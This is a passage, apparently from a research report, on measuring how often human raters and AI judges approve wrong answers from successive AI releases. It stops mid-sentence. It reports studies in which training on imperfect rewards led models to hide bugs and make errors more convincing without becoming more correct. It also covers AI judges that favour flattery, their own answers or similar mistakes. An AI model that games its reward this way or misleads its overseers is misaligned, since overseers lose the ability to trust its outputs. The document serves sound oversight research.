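Whether a false approval rate of 40% is high or low depends partly on how often people believe falsehoods from other people. Psychologists have studied this since at least 1941, usually by having some people tell truths and lies while others guess which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 such studies, which had 24,483 judges in total. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they believed 53% of the lies.

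In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements by strangers, and each statement lasted a little under a minute. In about nine out of ten samples, exactly half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges' average sensitivity (d′) was only 0.24, close to the figure of about 0.3 for people who read models' explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and far below the 1.09 of release A's invented raters.

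### Why people lean towards belief

The judges called about 57% of the statements true, although in most samples only half were. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. Its strength varied more from study to study than the judges' accuracy did, and groups of judges who caught more of the lies also tended to reject more of the truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that judges differed across studies mainly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell truths from lies.

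Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains the bias by proposing that people assume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) points out that this assumption is sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. If the theory is right, asking raters in a study to judge every answer makes them somewhat suspicious, so people who use the same model at work probably accept more of its errors than the raters do.

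Bond and DePaulo explain truth bias differently. People excuse their own lies but condemn other people's, so they hesitate to call a statement a lie, which would brand the speaker a liar. They also expect liars to look tormented, and most liars don't. This explanation applies poorly to AI, since a rater who rejects a chatbot's answer isn't accusing anyone of lying. Truth bias may therefore be weaker for AI answers than for human statements, unless people also presume that machines are honest.

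### How accuracy depends on the mix

The figure of 54% holds only when truths and lies are equally common. If a share t of the statements is true and the judges' two rates stay the same, then

share of correct verdicts = t × 0.61 + (1 − t) × 0.47

The table applies this to three mixes and adds the approval–correctness gap that the same judges would produce if the statements were a model's answers:

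| True statements | Correct verdicts | Statements judged true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 54% | +44 points |
| 50% | 54% | 57% | +7 points |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | −30 points |

When nine statements in ten are true, the judges are right about 60% of the time, even though they are no better at spotting lies. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) warn in *Deceptively simple* that the percentage of correct verdicts mixes skill with truth bias whenever truths and lies are unequal in number. They recommend signal detection measures instead.

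With raters this poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, a model's approval rate would rise by only about six points if its correctness rate rose from 10% to 90%. Truth bias also doesn't guarantee a positive gap, as the last row shows.

In practice, the two rates probably wouldn't stay the same. Junger and colleagues describe Street's theory that people who lack good evidence about a particular statement rely on how often they expect lies in that situation. Raters who have learned from daily use that AI models are usually right might therefore approve more answers, whether correct or not. The false approval rate would then rise from one release to the next even if the newer model's errors were no more persuasive.

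### Good liars and ordinary judges

Experience with liars helps surprisingly little. Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, cite the comparison from the 2006 meta-analysis. People whose work should have given them practice, such as police officers and psychiatrists, were right 54.5% of the time and novices 53.3%. A few groups, among them US Secret Service agents, have done better in single studies, but critics put those results down to chance. (Knowing how to catch liars is different from knowing the subject of an answer, which may matter much more.)

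Speakers differ far more in how believable they are than judges do in how accurately they spot lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 247 samples. The analysis measured how consistent people's scores were across statements or judges, on a scale where values near 0 mean mostly noise and 1 means perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.13 for judges' accuracy and 0.75 for speakers' credibility, which is the share of judges who believed them. Judges who did well on some statements were therefore only slightly more likely to do well on others, while speakers who convinced some judges usually convinced others too.

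Law and colleagues suspected that understanding a speaker's words might obscure differences in how well people detect lies. They asked 123 students in Australia who weren't fluent in German to judge whether German speakers were lying, then gave a similar test to 117 native German speakers. Neither group showed consistent individual differences in ability. Wright and colleagues did find a sign of individual skill in a competitive game with 51 players and £50 prizes, where the better liars were also better at detecting lies.

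In AI studies, then, replacing some raters with others of the same kind should change average sensitivity only a little, so a large change is more likely to come from the answers. But judges' readiness to believe was more consistent (0.43) than their accuracy, so an unusually trusting group of raters could still raise the false approval rate. And if models resemble human speakers, one release may be consistently more credible than another whether its answers are right or wrong.

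### Where the comparison with lying breaks down

A wrong AI answer need not be a lie, which is an attempt to make somebody believe what the speaker thinks is false. Dolan (2024), in *Scholars*, reports on philosophers who argue that chatbot errors aren't attempts to convey a belief. If they are right, the model isn't hiding anything, so raters can't look for signs of guilt or strain. This is a smaller loss than it might seem, because such signs help little even with human liars. According to the meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, human judges rarely rely on the wrong cues, and they do badly mainly because liars behave so much like people telling the truth.

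People who only read an answer don't seem to be at much of a disadvantage either. When Bond and DePaulo compared media within the same experiments, judges who read a transcript detected deception about as well as those who heard the speaker or watched video with sound. Judges who watched silent video did worse than those who read a transcript.

The bigger difference is that raters can often check an answer. Bond and DePaulo included only judgements that people made on the spot, without training or technical aids, but people discover most lies outside the laboratory in other ways. Junger and colleagues cite a study that asked people how they had discovered a lie. Information from third parties accounted for 32% of cases and physical evidence for 18%. People discovered only about 15% of the lies as they were told, and about 40% took more than a week to discover. Even analysing the content of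 a statement can help. Law and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71% for methods that do this.

People who judge AI answers can therefore do better or worse than the 54% from lie research. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students who could run the programs did much better than 54% before the model's training, while readers did worse than chance after training with the task-specific reward. People can do worse than chance when the wrong answers come with better arguments than the right ones, which rarely happens when strangers tell short lies to a camera.

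People may not use evidence even when they have access to it. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, including 958 who had faced an attempt and not fallen for it. Of those 958, 69% said they had recognised the fraud from what they already knew, and only about 8% had looked for more information. People who relied on searching were more likely to be victims, though perhaps because they searched when a fraud was harder to recognise. An AI study should record whether raters open the source or run the code, since allowing them to do so may make little difference.

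### What makes a wrong AI answer believable

In a 2026 experiment by communication scientists in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The two chatbots differed in both style and correctness, so the equal ratings don't prove that users missed the errors. Some may have noticed them and still preferred the fuller answers. To find out, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers written in the same style, and ask users whether each answer is correct instead of how good it is.

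People who rate AI answers may not judge correctness separately from other qualities, even when the rating form separates them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed anonymous models over three rounds of interdisciplinary tasks. They often confused correctness with other criteria, such as relevance and consistency. Fluent language, clear structure and plausible-looking citations hid errors from them, and they relied more on these surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the rating forms changed along with the tasks, so denser material may not be the only reason.

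Length is another surface cue that swayed people before chatbots existed. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Vrij and Baxter in which people watched 20 truthful and 20 deceptive videos. They tended to believe detailed descriptions and disbelieve short denials, whether or not the speaker was lying. In two experiments of their own with 241 students, Cash and colleagues found that descriptions were more believable when the speaker had given them three times instead of once, and this applied equally to honest and false descriptions. Polish may make AI answers more believable in the same way.

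Tone has less predictable effects. In a 24-person experiment that Aalborg University reported in 2025, participants found a chatbot more credible when it answered confidently, but some lost trust when it sounded too sure of itself and couldn't support its claims. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help were less likely to accept its errors when it was polite. Evaluators therefore need to measure whether raters accept a release's wrong answers, rather than assume that a friendlier or more confident release is more misleading.

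### A baseline from human-written answers

Evaluators need a baseline for how well the same raters spot wrong answers to the same kind of question, and no general figure can replace it. They can get one by mixing human-written answers into every round, some known to be right and some known to be wrong. These controls need the same verification as the models' answers, and raters shouldn't know who or what wrote any answer.

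Human-written controls, like stored answers from an earlier release, show whether raters have become more or less strict. They also provide a comparison that doesn't depend on any model's training. Suppose raters approve 40% of release A's wrong answers and 45% of the wrong controls. A year later, they approve 50% of release B's wrong answers and 51% of the same controls. The false approval rate for model answers has risen by ten points, but the rate for the controls has also risen by six, probably because the raters changed. The remaining four points are the best estimate of the new release's effect. In both years, raters approved the model's wrong answers slightly less often than the human-written ones.

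The correction makes the result less certain because the control rates also have sampling error. A study would need about 770 wrong answers from each release, instead of 385, to detect a ten-point rise beyond any change in the controls. It would also need about as many wrong controls in each round. Rating both releases in one session avoids some of these extra ratings, and the controls then serve mainly to link sessions that are months apart.

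Evaluators should measure approval separately for two kinds of wrong control answer. People who tried to answer the question and failed supply ordinary mistakes, while writers paid by the evaluators to defend a wrong answer supply something closer to lies. If raters approve a model's errors more often than those of the paid writers, the model misleads them more effectively than people who are trying to. The size of the error should also vary, because a baseline made only of glaring mistakes would make any model look deceptive by comparison. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) varied it in answers from GPT-3.5, asking people to rate genuine, slightly wrong and badly wrong versions.

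If the human-written controls are short and plain and the models' answers are long and neatly formatted, raters will soon learn to tell them apart and may judge them by different standards. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking the writers for answers of similar length and layout, though this removes some of the differences in style that make AI answers persuasive. They should then keep the controls unchanged from one release to the next and give them to raters who haven't seen them before. Raters may still judge the same controls differently over time, because an answer that looked well written next to one model's answers can look clumsy next to its successor's.

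## Who should rate, and how is their expertise held fixed?

A single false approval rate for all raters can hide which raters are missing the errors. Suppose half the raters in a study are members of the public and half are doctors, and their combined false approval rate for medical answers rises from 35% for release A to 45% for release B. The public's rate may have risen from 50% to 70% while the doctors' stayed at 20%, which would mean that doctors catch the new release's errors as reliably as before. Or the public's rate may have risen from 50% to 60% and the doctors' from 20% to 30%, which would mean that doctors are also missing a larger share of the errors.

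### Rater groups, time and tools

Evaluators can tell these cases apart by reporting each rater group separately. Four groups cover most of the range: lay people, lay people with training in the task, specialists from other fields, and specialists in the field of the question. Results from specialists in other fields show whether general skill with technical material is enough. It wasn't on GPQA, where they answered only 34% of the questions correctly.

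Raters' accuracy also depends on their time and tools. A lay person with an hour and a search engine may catch an error that a specialist misses in three minutes. A full design therefore tests every group with short and long time limits, and with and without tools such as web search, for a total of 16 conditions. If different raters judge the same 385 wrong and 385 right answers in each condition, each release would require 12,320 verdicts.

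Specialists' verdicts are expensive. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, paid general practitioners $130 an hour to review chatbot answers. Experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) took six minutes on average to check a fact. At that price and speed, 770 verdicts in one condition would cost about $10,000. A cheaper design keeps only lay raters and field specialists, and has each group work either quickly without tools or slowly with them. It can't separate the effects of time and tools, but it still covers the range from a hurried user to a careful reviewer.

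Suppose three releases produce these false approval rates on questions that all three got wrong:

| Rater group | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Trained lay people | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Specialists from other fields | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Specialists in the field | 15% | 17% | 35% |

If evaluators call a group reliable when it approves at most 30% of wrong answers, both groups of specialists are reliable for release A, only field specialists are for B, and no group is for C. Each release takes more expertise to check than the last. The 30% limit is arbitrary, so evaluators should set it before the first round. They should also publish the approval rates, because a group that moves from 29% to 31% would no longer count as reliable even though it has hardly changed.

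If the gap widens only among lay raters, specialists can still catch the errors, and the people most at risk are users who have no specialist to ask. A developer could respond by having specialists provide more of the training ratings. A gap in every group is harder to interpret. The errors may convince everyone, the time limit may be too short (which the longer conditions would reveal), or the answer key may be wrong. If most field specialists approve an answer that the key marks as wrong, evaluators should recheck the key before counting it as a model error.

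### What comparisons of raters have found

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers judged each answer as a whole and then section by section. GPT-5 also judged the sections. General practitioners and fact-checkers, hired separately, then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which the first judges had disagreed on. Measured against either group's decisions, a typical first-round rater found only about a fifth of the faulty sections, a false approval rate of roughly 80%. GPT-5 found 71% of the sections the practitioners considered faulty and 80% of those the fact-checkers did.

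The medical professionals in the first round found fewer errors than the students and the AI researchers, but Cecil and Freedman asked only the other two groups to find at least one source. The professionals may have trusted their memories, so the result doesn't show that medical knowledge is useless. Testing each group with and without tools would show whether the difference came from the people or from the checking.

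The reviewers' decisions are an imperfect ground truth. When two practitioners judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. The reviewers also read comments from the first-round raters and GPT-5, which may have led them to see some errors that weren't there.

Many of the errors did not show up in the overall verdicts. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was faulty, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate". Collecting one verdict per answer can therefore produce a much higher false approval rate than collecting one for each part, so the unit of judgement has to stay the same between releases.

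Evaluators with more experience don't always flag more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience read the same answers to questions about medication. They flagged wrong information in 46% of the chatbot's answers at the beginner level, 33% at the advanced level and 56% at the expert level. For the physicians' answers, the figures were 6% at the beginner level and 17% at the expert level. These are the evaluators' own judgments and weren't checked against a verified key, so the experts may have seen more errors or may just have been stricter.

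Studies that used only lay people disagree. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated AI answers of low accuracy about as highly as doctors' answers. In *But it sounded confident*, however, only 27% of 115 participants accepted a chatbot's inaccurate advice about chest pain and 22% accepted its inaccurate advice about a rash, while 62–87% accepted the accurate advice in other scenarios. Lay people's false approval rate evidently depends heavily on which errors they see, so comparing lay people from one study with specialists from another would be a poor test of the effect of expertise. None of these studies followed successive releases, so they can't show whether the level of expertise needed is rising.

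### Testing expertise

Evaluators should define expertise by a test, since a job title doesn't guarantee that someone will catch errors. Under the conditions of the study, candidates judge answers already known to be right or wrong. Evaluators then group the candidates by sensitivity (d′), so that nobody can qualify by rejecting everything. A field specialist passes the test in the question's field. A specialist from another field passes in their own field but not in the question's, like a cardiologist who can't spot errors in answers about infections.

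*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every other response counts as approval, their false approval rate was 56% and their d′ was about 1.1, similar to that of release A's invented raters in the earlier example. They also rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). Because raters can recognise an error without acting on it, the test should ask for the same kind of verdict as the study.

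A short test sorts people partly by luck. Suppose raters pass if they approve at most 25% of the wrong answers they are shown. Someone whose true rate is 40% has about a 13% chance of passing if the test contains 20 wrong answers, but only about a 1% chance if it contains 60. Those who pass will also do somewhat worse afterwards than their test scores suggest, because some of them were lucky, so evaluators should use fresh items to estimate how good each group is. The pass mark should be a fixed score, because if evaluators take the best fifth of applicants each year, the standard will change with whoever applies.

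The test must also define a wrong answer the same way the answer key does. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), 14 AI-generated answers had defects in material that went beyond the question. The human annotators tended to reject an answer for any error they considered important, even one in this extra material. If the key covers only what the question asked, these rejections count as mistakes, and specialists could have a higher false rejection rate than lay people who skip the extra material.

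### Keeping the groups the same

A group of raters can change over the years even if every member passed the same test. People leave, and those who stay get better with practice or grow careless. Re-rating stored answers from old models, as described earlier, can reveal these changes, but every group has to do it in every round.

Suppose field specialists approve 20% of release A's wrong answers in the first year and 20% of release B's in the second. If they approve only 14% of A's stored wrong answers in the second year, they have become better at catching errors, and B's errors are about six percentage points more convincing than A's despite the matching 20% rates. Each rater group needs its own correction, because specialists may improve with practice while lay raters get worse.

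Re-rating can also help to identify the cause:

- **Turnover:** if the continuing raters judge stored answers as before and the new ones don't, the group's membership has changed its standard.
- **Practice:** the continuing raters improve on stored answers that they haven't seen before. (If they had seen them, they might simply remember them.)
- **Fatigue:** false approvals increase towards the end of a session. Stored answers should therefore appear throughout, in random order. To limit fatigue, Cecil and Freedman let each reviewer do at most four tasks per batch.

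Raters who secretly consult AI are a bigger problem. The first-round raters of the medical answers caught about 21% of the errors and GPT-5 caught 71%, by the practitioners' standard. If a fifth of those raters had copied GPT-5's verdicts, the group would have caught 31%, and its false approval rate would have dropped from 79% to 69%. That drop could hide a ten-point rise caused by a more misleading release.

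To detect such copying, evaluators can divide the stored wrong answers into those that popular AI assistants mark as wrong and those they mark as correct. If raters suddenly catch many more of the first kind but no more of the second, they are probably using an assistant. One of the conditions can allow AI help, but then everyone should use the same saved version of the assistant. Evaluators should also monitor web search, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above the results.

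Stored answers can go out of date. A right answer about treatment may become wrong when medical guidelines change, and raters who keep up with their field will then reject it. Someone should recheck the key for stored answers before each round.

### Arena Expert: expert questions without tested raters

Public rankings seem to offer a cheaper source of expert judgements. In November 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) launched Arena Expert, which ranks models by votes on difficult professional questions. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes these as the hardest prompts from expert users. The expert ranking can differ considerably from the general one. In December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1,465 to 1,460 in the general ranking but trailed it by 1,440 to 1,545 in the expert ranking.

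But Arena selects expert prompts without testing whether the voters are experts. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) describes narrowing nearly six million prompts to about 40,000 expert ones answered by leading models. A person can write an expert-level prompt without being able to judge the answer, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. A patient may paste in a specialist's report, or a lawyer may ask a difficult question about tax because tax isn't their field.

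Even if every voter were an expert, the category couldn't show whether experts catch errors that others miss. Its votes record preferences and aren't checked against verified answers. The general and expert rankings also use different questions, so the change in Opus's lead could come from the voters, the questions or both. Gostev also points out that users' prompts and expectations have changed over the years, so the category isn't a fixed test.

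Scale's Showdown, another ranking based on users' votes, groups voters by the job titles on their résumés. This comes closer to defining groups of raters, but the groups still ask different questions. Scale Labs found that 61% of medical professionals' questions in their own field and 51% of legal professionals' were highly difficult, and that experts in every profession asked harder questions than other users. To separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the questions, lay people and professionals would have to judge the same answers.

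### AI judges as cheap raters

An AI judge costs little, doesn't tire and stays the same if evaluators keep using one version. It can also be accurate. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, the small model gpt-5.4-mini checked facts against medical reviews and passed a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator on that task.

A judge can be too accurate to stand in for people, though. GPT-5 caught more than three times as many errors in the medical answers as a first-round rater did, so using it in place of people would have made the false approval rate look far too low. Its figures are somewhat inflated because the sections the reviewers saw were chosen partly from its own findings. In repeat runs, its typical score was 67% or 74%, depending on the reviewers, still far above the human raters. Such a judge is more useful for finding errors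 in the answer key than for representing the public.

AI judges also prefer different things than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery or vagueness. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while the AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. If the only change in a new release were that it flattered users more, its approval would rise with these judges but not with people. Newer judges may have different preferences, which is a reason to repeat the comparison with them.

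#### Self-preference

Many AI judges rate their own answers too highly. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert annotations as a reference and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of related models.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that strong models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the measured effect to mistakes that judges make on questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answer. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg,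 2026) reports only a slight preference for the judge's own model family when the judges scored stories. The cause matters less for a study of approval, because a judge that approves a related model's wrong answer distorts the result just as much whether it makes the same mistake or favours that model's style.

#### Shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

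According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimate models that are less accurate than themselves and underestimate models that are more accurate. This is a serious problem for comparing releases, because a new release may overtake the judge. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and approves an answer only if it matches its own:

| | Release A | Release B |
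|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge approves | 45 | 67 |
| Right answers that the judge rejects | 5 | 18 |
| Wrong answers that the judge approves | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 30 | 5 |
| Approval–correctness gap | +15 points | −8 points |
| False approval rate | 40% | 67% |

The gap shrinks by 23 points and the false approval rate rises by 27, although the judge hasn't changed and no persuasion is involved. B's remaining errors are mostly on questions that the judge also gets wrong.

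Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is approximately

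n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

so these three were worth about 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, as their errors were about as similar as those of judges from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different, cheaper kind of AI judge.

#### Differences between model families

An AI judge can agree with people about one developer's releases and disagree about another's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared short stories from ordinary models with stories from models trained to reason before answering. They preferred stories from GPT-5, a reasoning model, to GPT-4o's in 60–63% of votes, but preferred stories from DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, to DeepSeek-V3's in only 43%. A set of AI judges, chosen because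 its scores had matched human ratings of earlier stories fairly well, favoured the reasoning model in all 40 GPT pairs and 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs.

The evidence is limited because the students agreed with one another barely more often than chance, and their preference for DeepSeek-V3 could also be due to chance. Stories also have no right answer, so the result concerns taste rather than missed errors. Still, a developer who relied on these judges would have concluded that readers overwhelmingly preferred the newer DeepSeek model, even though the students, if anything, preferred DeepSeek-V3.

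Evaluators who use an AI judge should therefore compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of wrong answers from every release and every model family. They can then estimate how often people would approve wrong answers by taking the judge's approval rate on all the wrong answers and adjusting it by the average difference between human and AI verdicts in the sample, giving the judge less weight the less it agrees with people. If human and AI verdicts correlate at 0.5, this reduces the number of human verdicts needed by a quarter at most, from 385 per release to about 290. To get close to that reduction, the judge would have to rate far more than 385 wrong answers.

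## Can harder tasks widen the gap on their own?

As a model improves, more of its remaining mistakes fall on hard questions, because it has stopped failing the easy ones. If raters find mistakes on hard questions more difficult to spot, the false approval rate rises even though the model has learned nothing about persuasion. Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever release wrote them:

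| | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 400 | 25 |
| Of these, approved (20%) | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, approved (60%) | 60 | 60 |
| Hard questions' share of wrong answers | 20% | 80% |
| False approval rate | 140 / 500 = 28% | 65 / 125 = 52% |

The rate nearly doubles, even though raters treat each kind of question exactly as before and approve fewer than half as many wrong answers in total.

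The approval–correctness gap shrinks in this example because the newer release makes far fewer mistakes. It widens if the questions get harder. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and the same raters approve 90% of its right answers. Its gap is about −1 point on a test with 80% easy questions and about 19 points on a test with 80% hard ones. The mix of questions gets harder when evaluators retire questions that models have mastered and when users bring harder problems to better models.

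### The obvious mistakes go first

Even on a single question, some mistakes are easier to see than others. One wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contradict itself halfway through, while another is tidy but overlooks a case. Suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers. Raters approve 10% of the 200 with blatant errors and 70% of the 100 with subtle ones, so its false approval rate is 30%. Further training removes 160 of the blatant errors and 20 of the subtle ones. The false approval rate among the remaining 120 is 50%, although the number of approved errors has fallen from 90 to 60. Training that rewards only correct answers could have this effect if blatant errors are also the easiest to remove.

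The best evidence of such selection comes from AI checkers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. They kept only problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and used one wrong answer per model for each problem. On mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B approved about 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Both models answered the same problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the difference.

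The researchers also checked the wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as models got stronger. When the strong models failed, an early oversight such as a missed case often led to a consistent, well-organised solution that was wrong throughout.

People might not be fooled to the same degree. The two Qwen models are also related, and AI judges tend to overlook mistakes that resemble their own, but the pattern held for nearly all the checkers. The study also did not separate selection from persuasion. The models differed in training as well as ability, and some of that training may have rewarded answers for looking right.

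The experiment by Wen and colleagues helps separate the two. After training on imperfect rewards, their models got hardly any more questions right, so the 18 to 24 point rise in false approval can't be explained by a general improvement that removed the obvious errors. When they trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy did improve, so selection could have an effect, yet false approval rose much less. In that experiment, at least, selection through greater accuracy seems to have had the weaker effect.

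### Hard to solve or hard to check?

Corrections for difficulty can go wrong if evaluators measure how hard a task is to do instead of how hard the result is to check. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used the anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" in their study of GPT and other models. They estimated from volunteers' expectations that about 97% of people would fail to solve it. But once a model suggests "acknowledgements", anybody can check the answer by crossing off the letters. By contrast, a fluent model can easily summarize a long report, but a rater has to read the report to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important.

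*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) says that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. It lists false claims that are easy to detect, such as those that conflict with arithmetic, cited evidence or well-indexed facts. A false claim that conflicts with none of these may take as much work to refute as the question took to answer.

A result in *Hard2Verify* (2025) is weaker evidence that checking is easy than it appears. Three models wrote solutions to advanced mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. But a checker that approved every step would score the same as the solver, because it would be correct about exactly the steps that were right. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving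 every step.

The format of the judgement also matters. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write as people in a given historical setting would have written, then gave each model its own low-scoring answers as options in a multiple-choice question. Reasoning models could typically tell that their own answers were the weak ones. But the team's earlier research had found that people who could pick out a genuine historical passage in a side-by-side comparison couldn't necessarily rate a passage on its own. Raters in a study of false approval have the harder task, because they judge answers one at a time.

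How hard a problem is to solve can be a poor guide to how often checkers approve wrong answers. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues sorted problems by how often models solved them, the share of wrong answers that ordinary checkers approved showed no clear trend, though two checkers that reasoned at length caught more errors on easier problems. Harder problems did lead checkers to reject more right answers. The checkers often worked out their own solution for comparison, and in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, that solution contained a mistake. Harder questions would therefore make these checkers approve a smaller share of right answers and tend to narrow the gap, the opposite of the effect in the first example.

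Evaluators should therefore group questions by how hard their answers are to check. They can estimate this from how often raters approve wrong answers to each question that were written by people or by models outside the comparison.

### Holding the mix constant

Anchor questions keep the test from getting harder, but the mix of wrong answers still changes because each release fails a different subset of the questions. Both releases in the first example could have answered the same 1,000 questions.

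Reweighting deals with that part of the problem. Evaluators calculate the false approval rate for each difficulty group and average the results with fixed weights:

reweighted f = Σ (weight of group × f in group)

With equal weights for easy and hard questions, both releases in the example have a rate of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, so the apparent rise of 24 points disappears.

The newer release, though, gave only 25 wrong answers to easy questions, so its 20% rate in that group has a margin of error of about 16 points. If it had given none, the rate would be undefined. The choice of weights also affects the result when the groups change by different amounts. If approval of wrong answers to hard questions rose from 60% to 70% and the easy group stayed at 20%, the reweighted rate would rise by five points with equal weights but by eight if hard questions had 80% of the weight. Evaluators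 should fix the weights in advance and publish the rate for each group.

Reweighting also assumes that wrong answers within a group are equally easy to catch, apart from any effect of the release itself. If the groups are broad, reweighting corrects for only part of the question mix. Even with narrow groups, a release that replaces obvious errors with subtle ones will have a higher reweighted rate.

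### Same question, different mistake

The finest grouping treats each question as its own group and compares the wrong answers both releases gave to it, so the question's difficulty can't favour either release. The two wrong answers may still be very different.

In one programming problem from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, cinema tickets cost 25 roubles, customers queue with notes of 25, 50 or 100, and the program must decide whether the clerk can always give change. The program the model wrote before training contained a line that could look for customers before the start of the list, and raters easily caught the error. The program it wrote after training was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests that raters wrote for it.

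Evaluators could match answers by type of mistake as well as by question. Reviewers who don't know which release produced an answer would label its mistake as, say, a calculation slip, a contradiction or an overlooked case. If raters approved the newer release's errors more often for every type, better presentation would become a more plausible explanation than a change in the kinds of mistake.

But this correction can remove too much. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training directly penalised bugs that simple tests reveal. The model could raise its reward by replacing visible bugs with hidden ones, even if it solved no more problems. Matching visible bugs with visible bugs would remove the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Evaluators should therefore report results both with and without this matching.

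Matching also works less well across many releases. Releases A and B can be compared on all the questions that both got wrong, but adding C limits the comparison to questions that all three got wrong. These are fewer and probably harder, so A's rate changes whenever a new release is added, even though A itself hasn't changed. Comparing only neighbouring releases avoids this, but then each comparison uses a different set of questions.

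### An item response model of approval

Item response theory can use all the ratings at once. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who have answered different questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which extends this with terms for other influences, such as how severe each rater is.

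For the approval of wrong answers, such a model could be:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = m + qᵢ − sⱼ + rₖ

Here p is the probability that rater j approves release k's wrong answer to question i, and ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The other terms are:

- **m**, the baseline for an average question, an average rater and release A
- **qᵢ**, how hard it is to spot mistakes in answers to question i
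- **sⱼ**, how readily rater j catches wrong answers
- **rₖ**, how much more convincing release k's wrong answers are than release A's

The analyst sets the release term for A to zero and makes the question terms and the rater terms each average zero. Otherwise, adding a constant to one set of terms and subtracting it from another would leave every prediction the same.

Suppose m is −0.41 and the release term for B is 0.41, which multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5. The probabilities are then:

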